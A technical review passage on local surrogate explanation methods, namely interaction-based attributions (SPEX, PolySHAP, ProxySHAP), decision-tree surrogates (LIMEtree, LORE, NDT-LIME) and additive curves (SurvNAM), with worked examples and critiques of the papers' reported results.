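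The kind of interaction matters too. Suppose that two sentences state the same fact, and the output is 0.9 if either remains and 0.1 if both are removed. The interaction is −0.8, as large as the one in "not bad". But the best additive fit gives each sentence an effect of 0.4, which is roughly right, even though it predicts an impossible 1.1 when both are present. An interaction that reverses an effect makes an additive fit much more misleading, and such reversals are probably more common between words than between sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that their surrogate ranked removals less accurately with words as features, and they suggest stronger dependencies between words as one possible reason.

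They expect linearity to fail when many sources repeat the same information, and recommend holding out a few queries to check each surrogate. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, object more generally that surrogates for this task have no accuracy guarantee. Their alternative estimates the effect of deleting each token on its own, with a guaranteed bound on the error if the model responds smoothly enough to partial masking. The number of evaluations doesn't depend on the length of the text, but the method needs access to the model's internal computations. It would also make the two repeated sentences both appear irrelevant, because deleting either one alone changes nothing.

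### Interactions in the SHAP family

SHAP scores a feature by its Shapley value, which is its average effect when features are added in random order. KernelSHAP estimates these values by fitting a linear surrogate to the model's outputs on masked inputs, with special weights on those inputs. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) adds interaction terms to that surrogate and then divides each interaction equally among its features. For "not bad", half of the 0.8 interaction goes to each word, so "not" scores −0.1 + 0.4 = 0.3 and "bad" scores −0.4 + 0.4 = 0, and the reader again learns that "bad" has no effect. Like PALE, which reduces a polynomial to its slopes, PolySHAP uses a richer surrogate to calculate a short explanation more accurately, but leaves the interactions out of that explanation.

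Even that benefit is limited. Many implementations of KernelSHAP already query each mask together with its opposite, and Fumagalli and colleagues prove that this gives exactly the same scores as adding a term for every pair of features. Improving on those scores therefore requires terms for triples, but with 60 or more features only a few of the many triples could be included, so the gains were modest.

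*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which does return interactions. Like ProxySPEX, it fits boosted trees, but it reads interactions off them faster, which makes deeper trees practical. It can also estimate and correct the trees' errors. Across 54 datasets, its interaction scores had lower errors than those from ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, an earlier extension of KernelSHAP to interactions. These errors don't directly show how well a short list of interactions would predict the black box. The correction helps with single features and often with pairs, but it can make scores for larger interactions less accurate, and Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features.

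### Reading a list of interactions

The explanation of "not bad" has an intercept and three other entries: "not" −0.1, "bad" −0.4, and "not" with "bad" +0.8. To predict the output after removing words from the text, a reader adds the intercept and every entry whose words all remain. Kang and colleagues give a similar example, "Her acting never fails to impress". Linear methods assign separate positive effects to "never" and "fails", while SPEX assigns a positive effect to the pair.

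Another of their examples is a variant of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave its most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was answering the familiar version of the puzzle, which is plausible, but the interaction doesn't establish it.

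A second model, Llama 3.2 3B, allowed a better check. SPEX gave negative effects to many words in the last sentence, a remark about not having stretched, while SHAP gave several words there positive scores. Deleting the sentence raised the model's accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%, which is consistent with the negative effects SPEX found.

The single-word entries are easy to misread because a word's effect depends on which other words are masked. "Bad" has a coefficient of −0.4 in the list, which is its effect when every other word is masked. In the Fourier form, which averages over all masks, its coefficient is 0. Deleting it from the full phrase lowers the output by 0.4, so its effect there is positive.

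The running example f = u + u² + 2uv has the same problem if the two features only record whether u and v are above zero. The best additive fit gives u an effect of 1 and v an effect of 0, with an R² of 0.288. Adding the interaction raises R² to 0.577 and changes the effects to 0 for u, −1 for v and 2 for the pair. A reader who looked only at the single-feature effects would now conclude that u is irrelevant, whereas the additive fit made v look irrelevant. The R² is also well below the 0.897 of a surrogate that uses u and uv with their raw values, because the binary features keep only the signs of u and v.

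Real lists are much longer. SPEX kept about 100 coefficients for reviews of 256 to 511 words, and ProxySPEX needed about 200. Each squared Fourier coefficient is a share of the variance, so it is easy to calculate what a shorter list would lose. But the Fourier form is hard to read, because every term affects every prediction and the reader has to check whether an odd or even number of its words are present. Converting it into sets of words that must all be present makes each entry easier to understand, but one Fourier coefficient for five words spreads over as many as 32 sets, and the coefficient for the full set is 32 times as large, as is any error in it. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are harder to understand than single-word scores and, like Kang and colleagues, call for better ways to display them.

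## LIMEtree: one decision tree for several classes

A decision tree can describe interactions without a list of coefficients, because the effect of one condition on a path can depend on the conditions before it. ProxySPEX uses trees only to calculate its list, but people can also read a small tree directly. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos call decision trees a typical surrogate for LIME, and several earlier methods fitted a tree to a single class. *LIMETREE* (Sokol and Flach, 2025) presents LIMEtree, which fits one tree to several classes at once.

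### Fitting a tree around one input

A regression tree predicts a number, and it starts from the same weighted samples as a linear surrogate. The fitting procedure puts all the samples in one group and tries dividing the group at every threshold of every feature. It keeps the split that most reduces the weighted squared error when each new group predicts its own weighted average. If the two groups have total weights W₁ and W₂ and average outputs m₁ and m₂, the reduction is

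W₁W₂ / (W₁ + W₂) · (m₁ − m₂)²

A good split therefore produces two large groups with very different averages. The procedure then splits each group in the same way until it reaches a limit on size or error. The final groups are the leaves, and the surrogate's output for any input is the average of its leaf. The usual measure of complexity is depth, the largest number of conditions on any path. A tree of depth k has at most 2^k leaves. Binary features have only one possible threshold, so each split separates the samples that contain a certain word or super-pixel from those that don't.

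The procedure only compares averages, so it does not require the output to follow a straight line. It also splits each branch separately, so a feature can raise the output in one branch and lower it in another.

A tree surrogate also does not need the features to be independent. When two features nearly always change together, a linear surrogate can shift weight from one to the other with hardly any effect on its fit, which makes both coefficients unreliable. A tree splits on one of the two and gains little from splitting on the other. Its outputs stay much the same whichever feature it uses, but a new set of samples may change which one that is, and so change the explanation the reader sees.

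On the two moons data, a small tree followed the boundary better than a line, without needing distance weights. *FAT Forensics* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and Flach, 2019) attributes the line's error to samples further away, which tilted it. Distance weights could prevent this, but the paper notes that a weighting that works in general is difficult to find.

### The worked example with four leaves

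For f = u + u² + 2uv on the original square, cutting at u = 0 and v = 0 gives four leaves with these averages:

| | v below 0 | v above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| u above 0 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| u below 0 | 1/3 | −2/3 |

The variance between the leaves is 1/2, so R² is (1/2)/(13/15) = 15/26, or 0.577, compared with 0.385 for the linear surrogate and 0.487 for the one with squares. The RMSE is 0.606. The tree is the same function as the surrogate with binary features and an interaction in the section on SPEX, but it is easier to read. Moving v from below zero to above it adds 1 to the prediction if u is positive and subtracts 1 if u is negative.

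Cuts at zero keep the arithmetic simple, but the fitting procedure would make its first cut at about u = 0.43 and then cut both branches at v = 0, which raises R² to 0.626. It would never start with v, because the average output is 1/3 on both sides of any cut on v. If the black box were 2uv alone, no first cut would reduce the error, and the procedure could stop without making one. Butler and colleagues found this weakness in ProxySPEX.

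In smaller neighbourhoods, the tree no longer fits better than the linear surrogate. At a half-width of 0.5, the tree with cuts at zero has an R² of 0.670, against 0.714 for the linear fit, and at 0.1 it has 0.746 against 0.984. Refitting helps because the tree can then use all three of its cuts on u, but four steps capture at most 15/16 of the variance of a straight line. All four leaves also meet at the explained input, so a tiny change there can move the tree's output from −2/3 to 4/3 while the black box's output stays close to 0. Trees are therefore better suited to a black box that changes in jumps or has strong interactions over a wide neighbourhood.

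### Several classes in one tree

The main example in *LIMETREE* is a photograph of a dog with a tennis ball, divided into eight segments. The black box gives "tennis ball" a probability of 99.28%, "golden retriever" 0.67% and "Labrador retriever" 0.04%. In LIME's separate explanations of the three classes, the segment with the ball has a weight of 0.71 for "tennis ball", −0.19 for "golden retriever" and −0.18 for "Labrador retriever". The dog's face has a positive weight for both breeds. Sokol and Flach point out that it is hard to work out from these weights how the black box distinguishes the two breeds.

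In LIMEtree, each leaf holds an average probability for every class being explained, and a single set of splits has to serve them all. The loss is

L = Σ π(z) · ½ Σ (f_c(z) − g_c(z′))² / Σ π(z)

where the inner sum covers the explained classes c. The factor of ½ keeps the loss between 0 and 1, because the inner sum reaches its maximum of 2 when the black box and the surrogate are each certain of a different class. With only one class, the factor is 1 and the loss is LIME's. The procedure starts with a shallow tree and adds splits until the loss falls to a target that the user sets. Complexity is either the depth divided by the number of binary features d, or the number of leaves divided by 2^d.

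A class whose probability hardly varies between samples contributes little to this loss, so the splits mostly reduce the error for the classes whose probabilities vary most. Sokol and Flach also warn that the probabilities in a leaf may add up to more than 1 and need rescaling. That should not happen if the averages for all classes use the same samples and weights, because they then add up to the average of the samples' total probabilities, each of which is at most 1.

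For the photograph, a tree of depth two splits first on whether the ball is visible. If it is, the tree predicts "tennis ball", more strongly if a neighbouring segment is also visible. If the ball is hidden, the tree splits next on whether the dog's face is visible. "Labrador retriever" scores higher than "golden retriever" when the face is hidden, and very slightly lower when it is visible.

A reader can take several kinds of explanation from the same tree, besides looking at its diagram:

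- A rule lists the conditions on one path. In a deeper tree for the photograph, keeping segments 3 to 6 and hiding the other four gives "Labrador retriever" 98%.
- A what-if gives the output after a chosen change, such as hiding the ball.
- A counterfactual is a change that would lead to a different class, preferably a small one.
- An exemplar is a sample from the relevant leaf, such as a version of the photograph with only two segments left that the black box still labels "tennis ball".
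- Feature importance adds up how much the splits on each feature reduce the error. The ball scores 0.45 and the next segment 0.13.

Because the explanations all come from one tree, they cannot contradict each other as explanations from separate surrogates can. The importance scores are the least informative because they are never negative and aren't specific to any class.

### Relabelling the leaves

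The leaf for "ball hidden, face visible" covers 64 of the 256 possible versions of the photograph, and its average probabilities for the two breeds are almost equal. But when Sokol and Flach hid only the ball, the black box gave "golden retriever" a probability of 97%. A reader who used the leaf to answer the most obvious question about the photograph, what the black box predicts without the ball, would be badly misled.

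LIMEtree has a variant that prevents this. For each leaf, it creates the least-altered version of the original input that reaches the leaf, hiding only the segments that the path requires to be hidden. It then queries the black box on that input and replaces the leaf's averages with the result. In the example, the leaf would now give "golden retriever" 97%. Sokol and Flach prove that the rules and counterfactuals read from the tree's structure are then exactly right for these inputs. The proof assumes that the black box always returns the same output for the same input, and that each binary description corresponds to exactly one input.

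The guarantee covers only one input per leaf, which for the depth-two tree is four of the 256 inputs. It comes entirely from overwriting the leaves, so it holds however poorly the tree fits, even if the splits are random. Fitting the tree provides a sensible choice of which inputs to check.

Relabelling also makes the surrogate less accurate on other inputs. A leaf's average minimises its squared error, so replacing the average m with another value r adds (r − m)² to the leaf's mean squared error. For example, a tree for the "not bad" classifier with a single split on "not" has leaf averages of 0.6 with "not" and 0.3 without it, and an R² of 0.36. Relabelling replaces these averages with the outputs for the least-altered input in each leaf, which are 0.8 for "not bad" and 0.1 for "bad". The tree is then exact for those two inputs but wrong by 0.4 for the other two. The mean squared error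 doubles from 0.04 to 0.08, and R² falls to −0.28. Distance weights reduce this effect because they favour inputs with few deletions.

### A leaf for every input

Sokol and Flach also guarantee that a complete tree has no error on any combination of present and absent features. With d binary features there are 2^d combinations, and a tree of depth d can give each its own leaf. Ten segments need 1,024 leaves, and 20 need more than a million. The black box has to process every combination, which is practical for small d. Twelve segments take 4,096 queries, fewer than the 5,000 that LIME makes by default for text.

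Such a tree is a lookup table that stores the black box's output for every combination. It simplifies nothing, so it would be just as exact for a black box whose outputs followed no pattern. Sokol and Flach themselves say it can be thought of as extreme overfitting.

LIMEtree argues that readers don't need to see the whole tree. Counterfactuals, what-ifs and importance scores stay short however large the tree is, and a complete tree offers more counterfactuals to choose from. Only the tree diagram becomes unreadable, and participants in the pilot study already found it difficult to use with three segments. Rules can grow to d conditions, but for an image they can be shown as a picture with some segments blacked out. LIMEtree also argues that d should be small anyway, since people cannot follow an explanation with many parts.

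This is a fair defence of the individual statements, but a direct search through the stored outputs would find the same counterfactuals without a tree. Each counterfactual also describes only one altered image and may not hold for similar ones. In the photograph, hiding the ball changes the prediction to "golden retriever", while hiding the ball and segment 1 changes it back to "tennis ball". Neighbouring segments probably contain some of the ball's pixels. Keeping the ball and hiding segments 2, 3 and 7 gives "golden retriever" with 54%. All of these statements are correct, and finding such oddities is useful for debugging. A reader who saw only the first would still get too simple a picture, and the complete tree's perfect fidelity does not reveal this.

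### Tests on images and tables

Sokol and Flach compared LIMEtree with LIME on three image datasets and two tabular ones. For images, they used pretrained neural networks and every combination of hidden segments rather than a random sample. They fitted one linear LIME surrogate per class. They also switched off LIME's feature selection, which gave it a coefficient for every feature and its best possible fidelity. The table shows the average loss for the three most probable classes together (lower is better). The relabelled trees have three quarters of the full depth for images and the full depth for tabular data.

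| Data | LIME | Tree at 2/3 depth | Relabelled tree | Complete tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.027 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.069 | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Wine | 0.032 | 0.009 | 0.580 | 0.008 |
| Forest cover types | 0.062 | 0.007 | 0.351 | 0.007 |

At two thirds of its full depth, the ordinary tree's loss is between a ninth and a third of LIME's, so the tree must match LIME at a shallower depth. For the most probable class on ImageNet, the typical error falls from about 19 percentage points to about 8. The guarantee makes the loss zero for complete trees, so those zeros are not a finding about the black boxes.

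Sokol and Flach describe this as beating LIME at two thirds of its complexity, but that compares a tree's depth with the number of coefficients in LIME. The tree is more faithful but also much larger. With nine segments, two thirds of the full depth is six levels, which allows 64 leaves, while LIME has nine weights and an intercept.

The image results show that interactions between segments matter. If nine segments had equal, additive effects, a linear surrogate would be exact, and a tree with six levels would explain only two thirds of the variance under equal weights. The trees could outperform LIME only because the interactions LIME missed mattered more than the segments the trees left out.

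The tabular results are harder to interpret. The forest data has 54 features, so two thirds of the full depth is 36 levels. Sokol and Flach fitted each tree to 10,000 samples, and a tree that deep can isolate very small groups of them. They don't mention separate test samples, so some of the low loss may be due to overfitting.

### Why binned features break the guarantees

Relabelling made the trees for tabular data far worse than LIME, with a loss of 0.580 on the wine data. The binary features cause this. A list of ones and zeros determines exactly one altered text or image, but for a binned continuous feature it only narrows the value down to one bin or to all the others, so each list describes infinitely many inputs, with different outputs.

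To query the black box on such a list, an explainer must invent the missing values. LIME draws each one from a normal distribution fitted to the bin and truncated at its edges, which Sokol and colleagues identify as a source of randomness in its explanations. A relabelled leaf therefore gets the black box's output for one arbitrary input. Similarly, the complete tree fails because inputs with the same list must share a leaf, and one number cannot match all their outputs.

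If the two features record only the signs of u and v, the four-leaf tree in the worked example is a complete tree of this kind, and no further split is possible. It still leaves 42% of the variance unexplained. In the leaf where u and v are both positive, the black box's output ranges from 0 to 4. Relabelling each leaf with the output at a random point inside it would double the expected squared error and lower R² to about 0.15.

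On the wine data, however, relabelling the complete tree raised its loss about seventyfold. Random draws from the samples in each leaf should only have roughly doubled the loss. Sokol and Flach had fitted the tree to samples generated separately, in the original feature space, and the made-up inputs were probably very different from those samples.

The simplest remedy is to fit the tree to the raw values, as the tabular methods NDT-LIME and LORE do. The tree then chooses its own thresholds, which act as bin boundaries placed where the black box's output changes. This no longer guarantees zero error, because a tree with finitely many leaves cannot reproduce a sloping surface. A large enough tree could still match a random forest exactly, because the forest's output is a set of flat steps.

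## NDT-LIME and LORE: decision trees for tabular data

A decision tree that learns its thresholds from raw values produces conditions such as "income at most 900", which people can check against their own records. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) introduced LORE (LOcal Rule-based Explanations), which explains predictions with such conditions and shows the reader only a few paths from the tree. NDT-LIME, from 2026, instead softens the tree's splits so the surrogate can approximate a smooth black box more closely.

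### LORE: one rule and some alternatives

LORE explains a yes-or-no decision. Random changes to a clear-cut case may nearly all leave the decision the same, and a tree then has nothing to separate. LORE therefore breeds its samples with a genetic algorithm. It starts with copies of the input, swaps feature values between pairs of samples, replaces some values with random ones from the data, and keeps the samples with the highest fitness:

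fitness(z) = [same decision as x] + (1 − d(x, z)) − [z identical to x]

Each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and d is a distance between 0 and 1. A second run rewards samples with a different decision. After ten generations, the samples are close variants of the input, half with the same decision and half with the opposite one. This is a supervised neighbourhood, meaning that it depends on the model's output as well as on distances between inputs.

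LORE then fits a classification tree, typically four or five levels deep. In one of Guidotti and colleagues' examples, a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 is refused a loan. The clerk's path through the tree gives the main rule, which is that clerks aged at most 25 with an income of at most 900 are refused. The paths to leaves that grant the loan give possible counterfactual rules, and LORE keeps those with the fewest conditions that the applicant fails. Two paths require a single change, either an income above 900 or a different type of job. LORE drops two others that require two changes.

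On the COMPAS criminal risk data and the German credit data, the tree matched the black box's decisions on the samples with an F1 score of about 0.99, where 1 is perfect. A single deeper tree for the whole test set scored 0.94 on COMPAS and 0.57 on the German data. Guidotti and colleagues also checked how often each surrogate reproduced the black box's decision for the input being explained. LORE did better than LIME in six of nine combinations of dataset and black box, including all three with random forests. LIME did better in the other three, including a neural network on census data, where it reproduced 99.8% of decisions and LORE reproduced 91.8%.

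The tree's threshold may be some way from the real decision boundary despite the score of 0.99. The score is computed on the same samples that the tree was fitted to, and the genetic algorithm tends to gather these into two groups on either side of the boundary. If there is a gap between the groups, a cut anywhere in the gap separates them perfectly.

Guidotti and colleagues tested the counterfactuals by moving inputs just past the tree's thresholds, for instance to an income slightly above 900, and querying the black box again. It agreed with the tree in only 59% of cases, so an applicant who followed LORE's advice exactly would still often have been refused. Simpler ways of generating the neighbourhood did worse, at 35% to 50%.

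### Merging several trees

Trees are unstable because each split determines which samples the later splits can use. A slightly different set of samples can change the first split and every split below it. When Guidotti and colleagues ran LORE ten times on the same input to explain neural networks, the overlap between the features in the resulting rules averaged 0.69 on the credit data and 0.83 on COMPAS (1 means identical sets).

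In *Stable and actionable explanations of black-box models through factual and counterfactual rules* (2022), Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues reduce this problem by generating five neighbourhoods, fitting a tree to each and merging the five trees into one. They measure instability as the largest difference between explanations from five runs on the same input. It fell from 0.259 with the original LORE to 0.107 with the merged tree, compared with 0.159 for LIME and 0.017 for SHAP. Fidelity stayed at 0.99, but an explanation took more than five minutes on average.

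The new version also lets users list features that cannot change, such as race. On COMPAS, a rule showing that a Black defendant would be classified as low-risk if they were white may help a judge spot bias, but the defendant cannot act on it. LORE now also withholds a counterfactual example if the black box does not confirm it.

Merging lowered the main rule's precision, the share of samples meeting its conditions that get the stated decision, from 0.993 to 0.772. It also raised the rule's coverage, the share of the neighbourhood that meets the conditions, from 0.49 to 0.74, and Guidotti and colleagues regard this greater generality as a benefit. But only half of the neighbourhood has the same decision as the input, so a rule that covers 74% of it must be wrong for at least 24% of all samples. A tree containing that rule could not have a fidelity of 0.99 on those samples, so the reported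 figures are inconsistent.

A variant in the same paper avoids the problem. It pools the five neighbourhoods, labels the samples with the five trees and fits one new tree to them. Its instability over repeated runs was also 0.107, its precision was 0.998, and it was slightly faster. The rules were longer, with about five conditions instead of four.

### NDT-LIME: a tree rewritten as a network

LORE's trees predict classes, so they cannot show that a probability rises gradually with income. In NDT-LIME, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos fit an ordinary regression tree to weighted samples, then convert it into a small neural network called a neural decision tree.

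The network's first layer has one neuron for each split, which returns +1 if the feature is above the threshold and −1 if it is below. The second layer has one neuron for each leaf. Each of these neurons adds 1 for every condition on its path that the input meets and subtracts 1 for every one the input fails, then subtracts an offset so that the total is positive only if the input meets every condition. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos give an offset of (l − 1)/2 for a path of l conditions, which works for one or two conditions, but longer paths need a larger offset, such as l − 1. The output is the value of the one active leaf, so the network still computes exactly the same function as the tree.

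The next step replaces each jump from −1 to +1 with the smooth curve tanh(γt), where t is the distance from the threshold and γ is the sharpness. At γ = 100 the curve is almost a jump. At γ = 1, which NDT-LIME uses in both layers, it rises from −0.76 one unit below the threshold to 0.76 one unit above. Because the curve has a slope everywhere, gradient descent can adjust all the thresholds and leaf values together to reduce the weighted squared error. The usual algorithm for training a tree sets the splits one at a time and never revises them. Without this fine-tuning, softening the splits badly distorted the boundary between the classes in an example with two features of the wine data.

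Bouyahia and Kalogeratos compared the three surrogate families on eight datasets. The black box was always a neural network with four hidden layers. The table gives the average R², followed by a stability score, which is the average cosine similarity between the feature importances from repeated runs on the same input. A score of 1 means that the importances keep the same proportions in every run.

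| Dataset | R²: linear | R²: plain tree | R²: neural tree | Stability: linear | Stability: plain tree | Stability: neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 | 0.997 | 0.986 | 0.991 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.943 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.961 | 0.816 |
| Covertype | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 | 0.984 | 0.983 | 0.931 |
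| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.990 |

The neural tree has a higher R² than the plain tree on every dataset and beats the linear surrogate on all but Ames Housing. The largest gain is on California Housing, where a plain tree already captures most of what a linear surrogate misses. These are good results for neural trees, but Bouyahia and Kalogeratos do not say whether they computed R² on fresh samples. The black box was also smooth, which suits a smooth surrogate like the neural tree, whereas a random forest might have favoured the plain tree.

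Better sampling can achieve some of the same gain. GLIME, also in the comparison, keeps the linear surrogate but draws its samples close to the input instead of down-weighting distant ones. Averaged over the eight datasets, R² is 0.51 for standard linear LIME, 0.66 for GLIME and 0.75 for the neural tree. GLIME beats the neural tree on Breast Cancer (0.825) and Ames Housing (0.913). The comparison is fair only if all the methods were scored on the same neighbourhoods, since samples closer to the input are easier for a linear surrogate to fit.

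### Why a line can beat a tree

On Diabetes and Ames Housing, the plain tree does much worse than the linear surrogate. The linear R² of almost 0.9 shows that the black box is nearly linear around most of these inputs, and a tree needs many splits to approximate a slope.

Suppose the output is a sum of ten features that have equal linear effects and are each spread evenly over their range. Splitting one feature in the middle captures three quarters of its variance, which is 7.5% of the total. A tree with four levels can use a different feature at each level, so its 16 leaves explain 30% of the variance. Even a tree with ten levels and 1,024 leaves explains only 75%. A linear surrogate explains all the variance with ten slopes and an intercept. The plain trees in the table did better than 30%, probably because a few features had much larger effects than the rest.

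A narrow neighbourhood also favours the linear surrogate over the tree. In the worked example, the four-leaf tree with cuts at zero has a higher R² than the linear surrogate only if the half-width of the square is above 0.577.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos also derive error bounds for the three families, but the ranking they draw from them is unreliable because it puts plain trees ahead of neural trees, even though their bound for neural trees falls faster with depth. The bound for linear surrogates depends on the radius rather than on depth, so the bounds can't be used to rank linear surrogates against trees in general. In another experiment, they added hidden layers to the black box, and the linear surrogate's R² often fell below 0.2 when there were three or more. It did not fall that low on Diabetes and Ames Housing, where the black box has four hidden layers.

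A neural tree can approximate a line because tanh is almost straight near zero, which probably explains its rise from 0.562 to 0.920 on Diabetes. It reaches only 0.713 on Ames Housing, which has 80 features. If each split neuron can use only one feature, a small tree leaves most of them out. If training can instead connect every neuron to every feature, the network could come very close to the linear surrogate, and the shortfall would come from poor optimisation. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos do not report the depth of their trees, which would help decide between these explanations. LIME-SUP avoids the difficulty by putting a linear model in each leaf.

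### Is lower stability a defect?

The neural tree's stability is lowest on Digits, at 0.816. If each run's explanation is a fixed part plus independent noise, the stability score is roughly the fixed part's share of the explanation's squared length. The noise share is then about 18% for the neural tree, 4% for the plain tree and 2% for the linear surrogate.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that this is not a sign of inferiority, because a more expressive surrogate picks up subtle patterns in each set of samples. They are right that stability alone is of little use. DLIME, a variant without random sampling, has a stability of exactly 1 on all eight datasets but an R² of only 0.260 on California Housing.

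But expressiveness does not explain the drop in stability on Digits very well, since the same kind of surrogate has a stability of 0.998 on Diabetes and Wine. Their analysis also attributes some of the variation to random initialisation and optimisation, which are unrelated to the black box. Most of the gain in fidelity was also possible without the instability. On Digits, GLIME reaches an R² of 0.510 with a stability of 0.990, while the neural tree reaches an R² of 0.577.

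The NDT-LIME paper also suggests that more variance can raise the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. This would be true if someone ran the method many times, scored each result on fresh samples and kept the best, but NDT-LIME produces a single explanation, so the variance only adds error. The stabilised version of LORE takes the opposite and sounder approach of combining several runs to reduce the noise.

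A better defence would be that some features are interchangeable. Neighbouring pixels of a digit often carry the same information, so two explanations that highlight different pixels could be equally faithful. Readers would still need to know that the alternatives exist. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) demonstrates one way to inform readers, which is to fit 500 surrogates to separate draws of the neighbourhood and plot the spread of their coefficients.

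The plain tree's high stability scores also need careful interpretation because they are based on feature importances, not rules. Tree importance scores are usually nonnegative, and even two long lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. Adding up importance over the whole tree also hides changes in the order of the splits, which would give the reader a different rule.

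Bouyahia and Kalogeratos also claim that soft splits make explanations change smoothly from one input to the next. They prove that the gradient of a neural tree is continuous, but the proof covers a single fitted tree, and NDT-LIME fits a new one for every input. When they compared the explanations of neighbouring inputs, the neural tree produced the most similar explanations on only four of the eight datasets.

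### Reading a path through soft splits

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos maintain that a reader can still trace a path from the root to a leaf when the splits are soft. However, every leaf then contributes to the output, so the path does not fully determine it as it would in an ordinary tree.

In the worked example, the point u = v = 0.5 is in the middle of one of the tree's four leaves, and the ordinary tree returns that leaf's average, 4/3. After conversion with a sharpness of 1, but before fine-tuning, this leaf has a weight of 0.70, and the other three have weights of 0.27, 0.27 and 0.05. The weights add up to 1.29, so the correct leaf has only 54% of the total, and the output, 0.86, is not a weighted average of the leaves. At a sharpness of 100, the correct leaf would have practically all the weight.

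Frosst and Hinton (2017) faced the same choice with a different kind of soft tree in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*. Averaging over all the leaves made their model slightly more accurate, but explaining a prediction then involved every split in the tree. They used only the most probable leaf, so that the path to it fully explained the output. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) also notes that readers of a soft tree have to follow several paths at once and cannot take a single leaf's value as the prediction.

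In *To tree or not to tree?*, Mérida, Kalogeratos and Mougeot (2022) had earlier studied these neural trees as stand-alone classifiers. They tried 36 levels of sharpness, with 1 the softest, and found that low values make the model behave more like an ordinary neural network. They describe choosing the more flexible model as sacrificing explainability. On a spam dataset, where a sharpness of 1 worked best, the neural tree's agreement with the original tree was 0.845 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original rules would therefore still give the same class as the neural tree for most emails, but agreement on classes is weak evidence of how closely the rules follow a probability or a price.

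The fidelity table roughly shows what the rules leave out. On California Housing, the plain tree already has an R² of 0.890, so its path is a fair summary of a surrogate that reaches 0.960. On Diabetes, R² rises from 0.562 to 0.920, and the original path misses more than a third of the variance. Fine-tuning may also have improved the thresholds or made the splits sharper, since larger weights have the same effect as a larger γ. Restoring hard splits after fine-tuning and measuring R² again would show how much a path can explain, but Bouyahia and Kalogeratos do not report this test.

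*Neural Random Forests* (2016), which converts whole forests into networks, notes that keeping only the tree's original connections during training preserves some interpretability. With full connections, the tree is just a starting point, and a split may come to combine income, age and debt rather than test a condition such as "income above 900".

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos represent each explanation as a list of feature importances in their stability tests and as the neural tree's gradient in their theory. Either form is as short as a LIME explanation but, like PALE's list of slopes, omits the interactions that the surrogate has captured.

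## HF-LIME: splines and additive curves

An additive surrogate has no interactions to leave out, because it is a sum of one curve per feature:

g(x) = b₀ + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₙ(xₙ)

The reader gets one small plot per feature. To predict the output for a changed input, they read a height off each plot and add the heights to the intercept. Nobody has to think about two features at once. (Some writers use "additive" differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls LIME itself an additive surrogate, meaning a sum of one number for each feature that is present.)

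When the features vary independently in the neighbourhood, the best curve for a feature is the black box's average output at each of its values, up to a constant. In the worked example, the curve for u is u + u². For v, the average is 1/3 everywhere, so its curve is flat. The best additive surrogate is u + u², with an R² of 0.487, the same as with squared terms alone. More flexible curves cannot improve on this, because no function of u alone or v alone can approximate 2uv. A round neighbourhood gives the same result, since every sample (u, v) has an equally likely mirror image (u, −v) where the interaction has the opposite sign.

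A flat plot may mislead more than a coefficient of zero, because it seems to show that v has no effect anywhere in its range.

### SurvNAM: curves around one patient

*SurvNAM* (Utkin, Satyukov and Konstantinov, 2021) used additive curves to explain survival models, which predict when an event such as death will happen. The black box was a random survival forest of 500 trees. For each patient, the forest returns a cumulative hazard H(t), the risk accumulated up to time t. The probability of surviving to time t is exp(−H(t)).

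An earlier method, SurvLIME, imitates such a black box near one patient with the Cox model, which multiplies a baseline hazard H₀(t) by the exponential of a weighted sum of features. SurvNAM replaces the weighted sum with curves:

H(t | x) ≈ H₀(t) · exp(g₁(x₁) + … + gₙ(xₙ))

Each curve is a small neural network with a single input, and the networks are trained together as a neural additive model. SurvNAM generates 100 synthetic patients around the real one, queries the forest for each, and minimises the weighted squared difference between the forest's log hazard and the additive model's, summed over time.

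The curves do not depend on time, so this loss is lowest when their sum matches the time-average of log H(t | x) − log H₀(t). In effect, SurvNAM fits an additive regression to one number per synthetic patient. A feature that raises the cumulative hazard early and lowers it later can get a flat curve, for much the same reason that v does.

In data on 686 women with breast cancer, Utkin and colleagues explained the prediction for a 44-year-old with six positive lymph nodes. The curve for the number of nodes fell between zero and two, then rose steeply. They considered the dip medically implausible and attributed it to overfitting. The dip could also be present in the forest's own predictions, in which case an explanation ought to reveal it. Querying the forest with different numbers of nodes would have shown whether it was.

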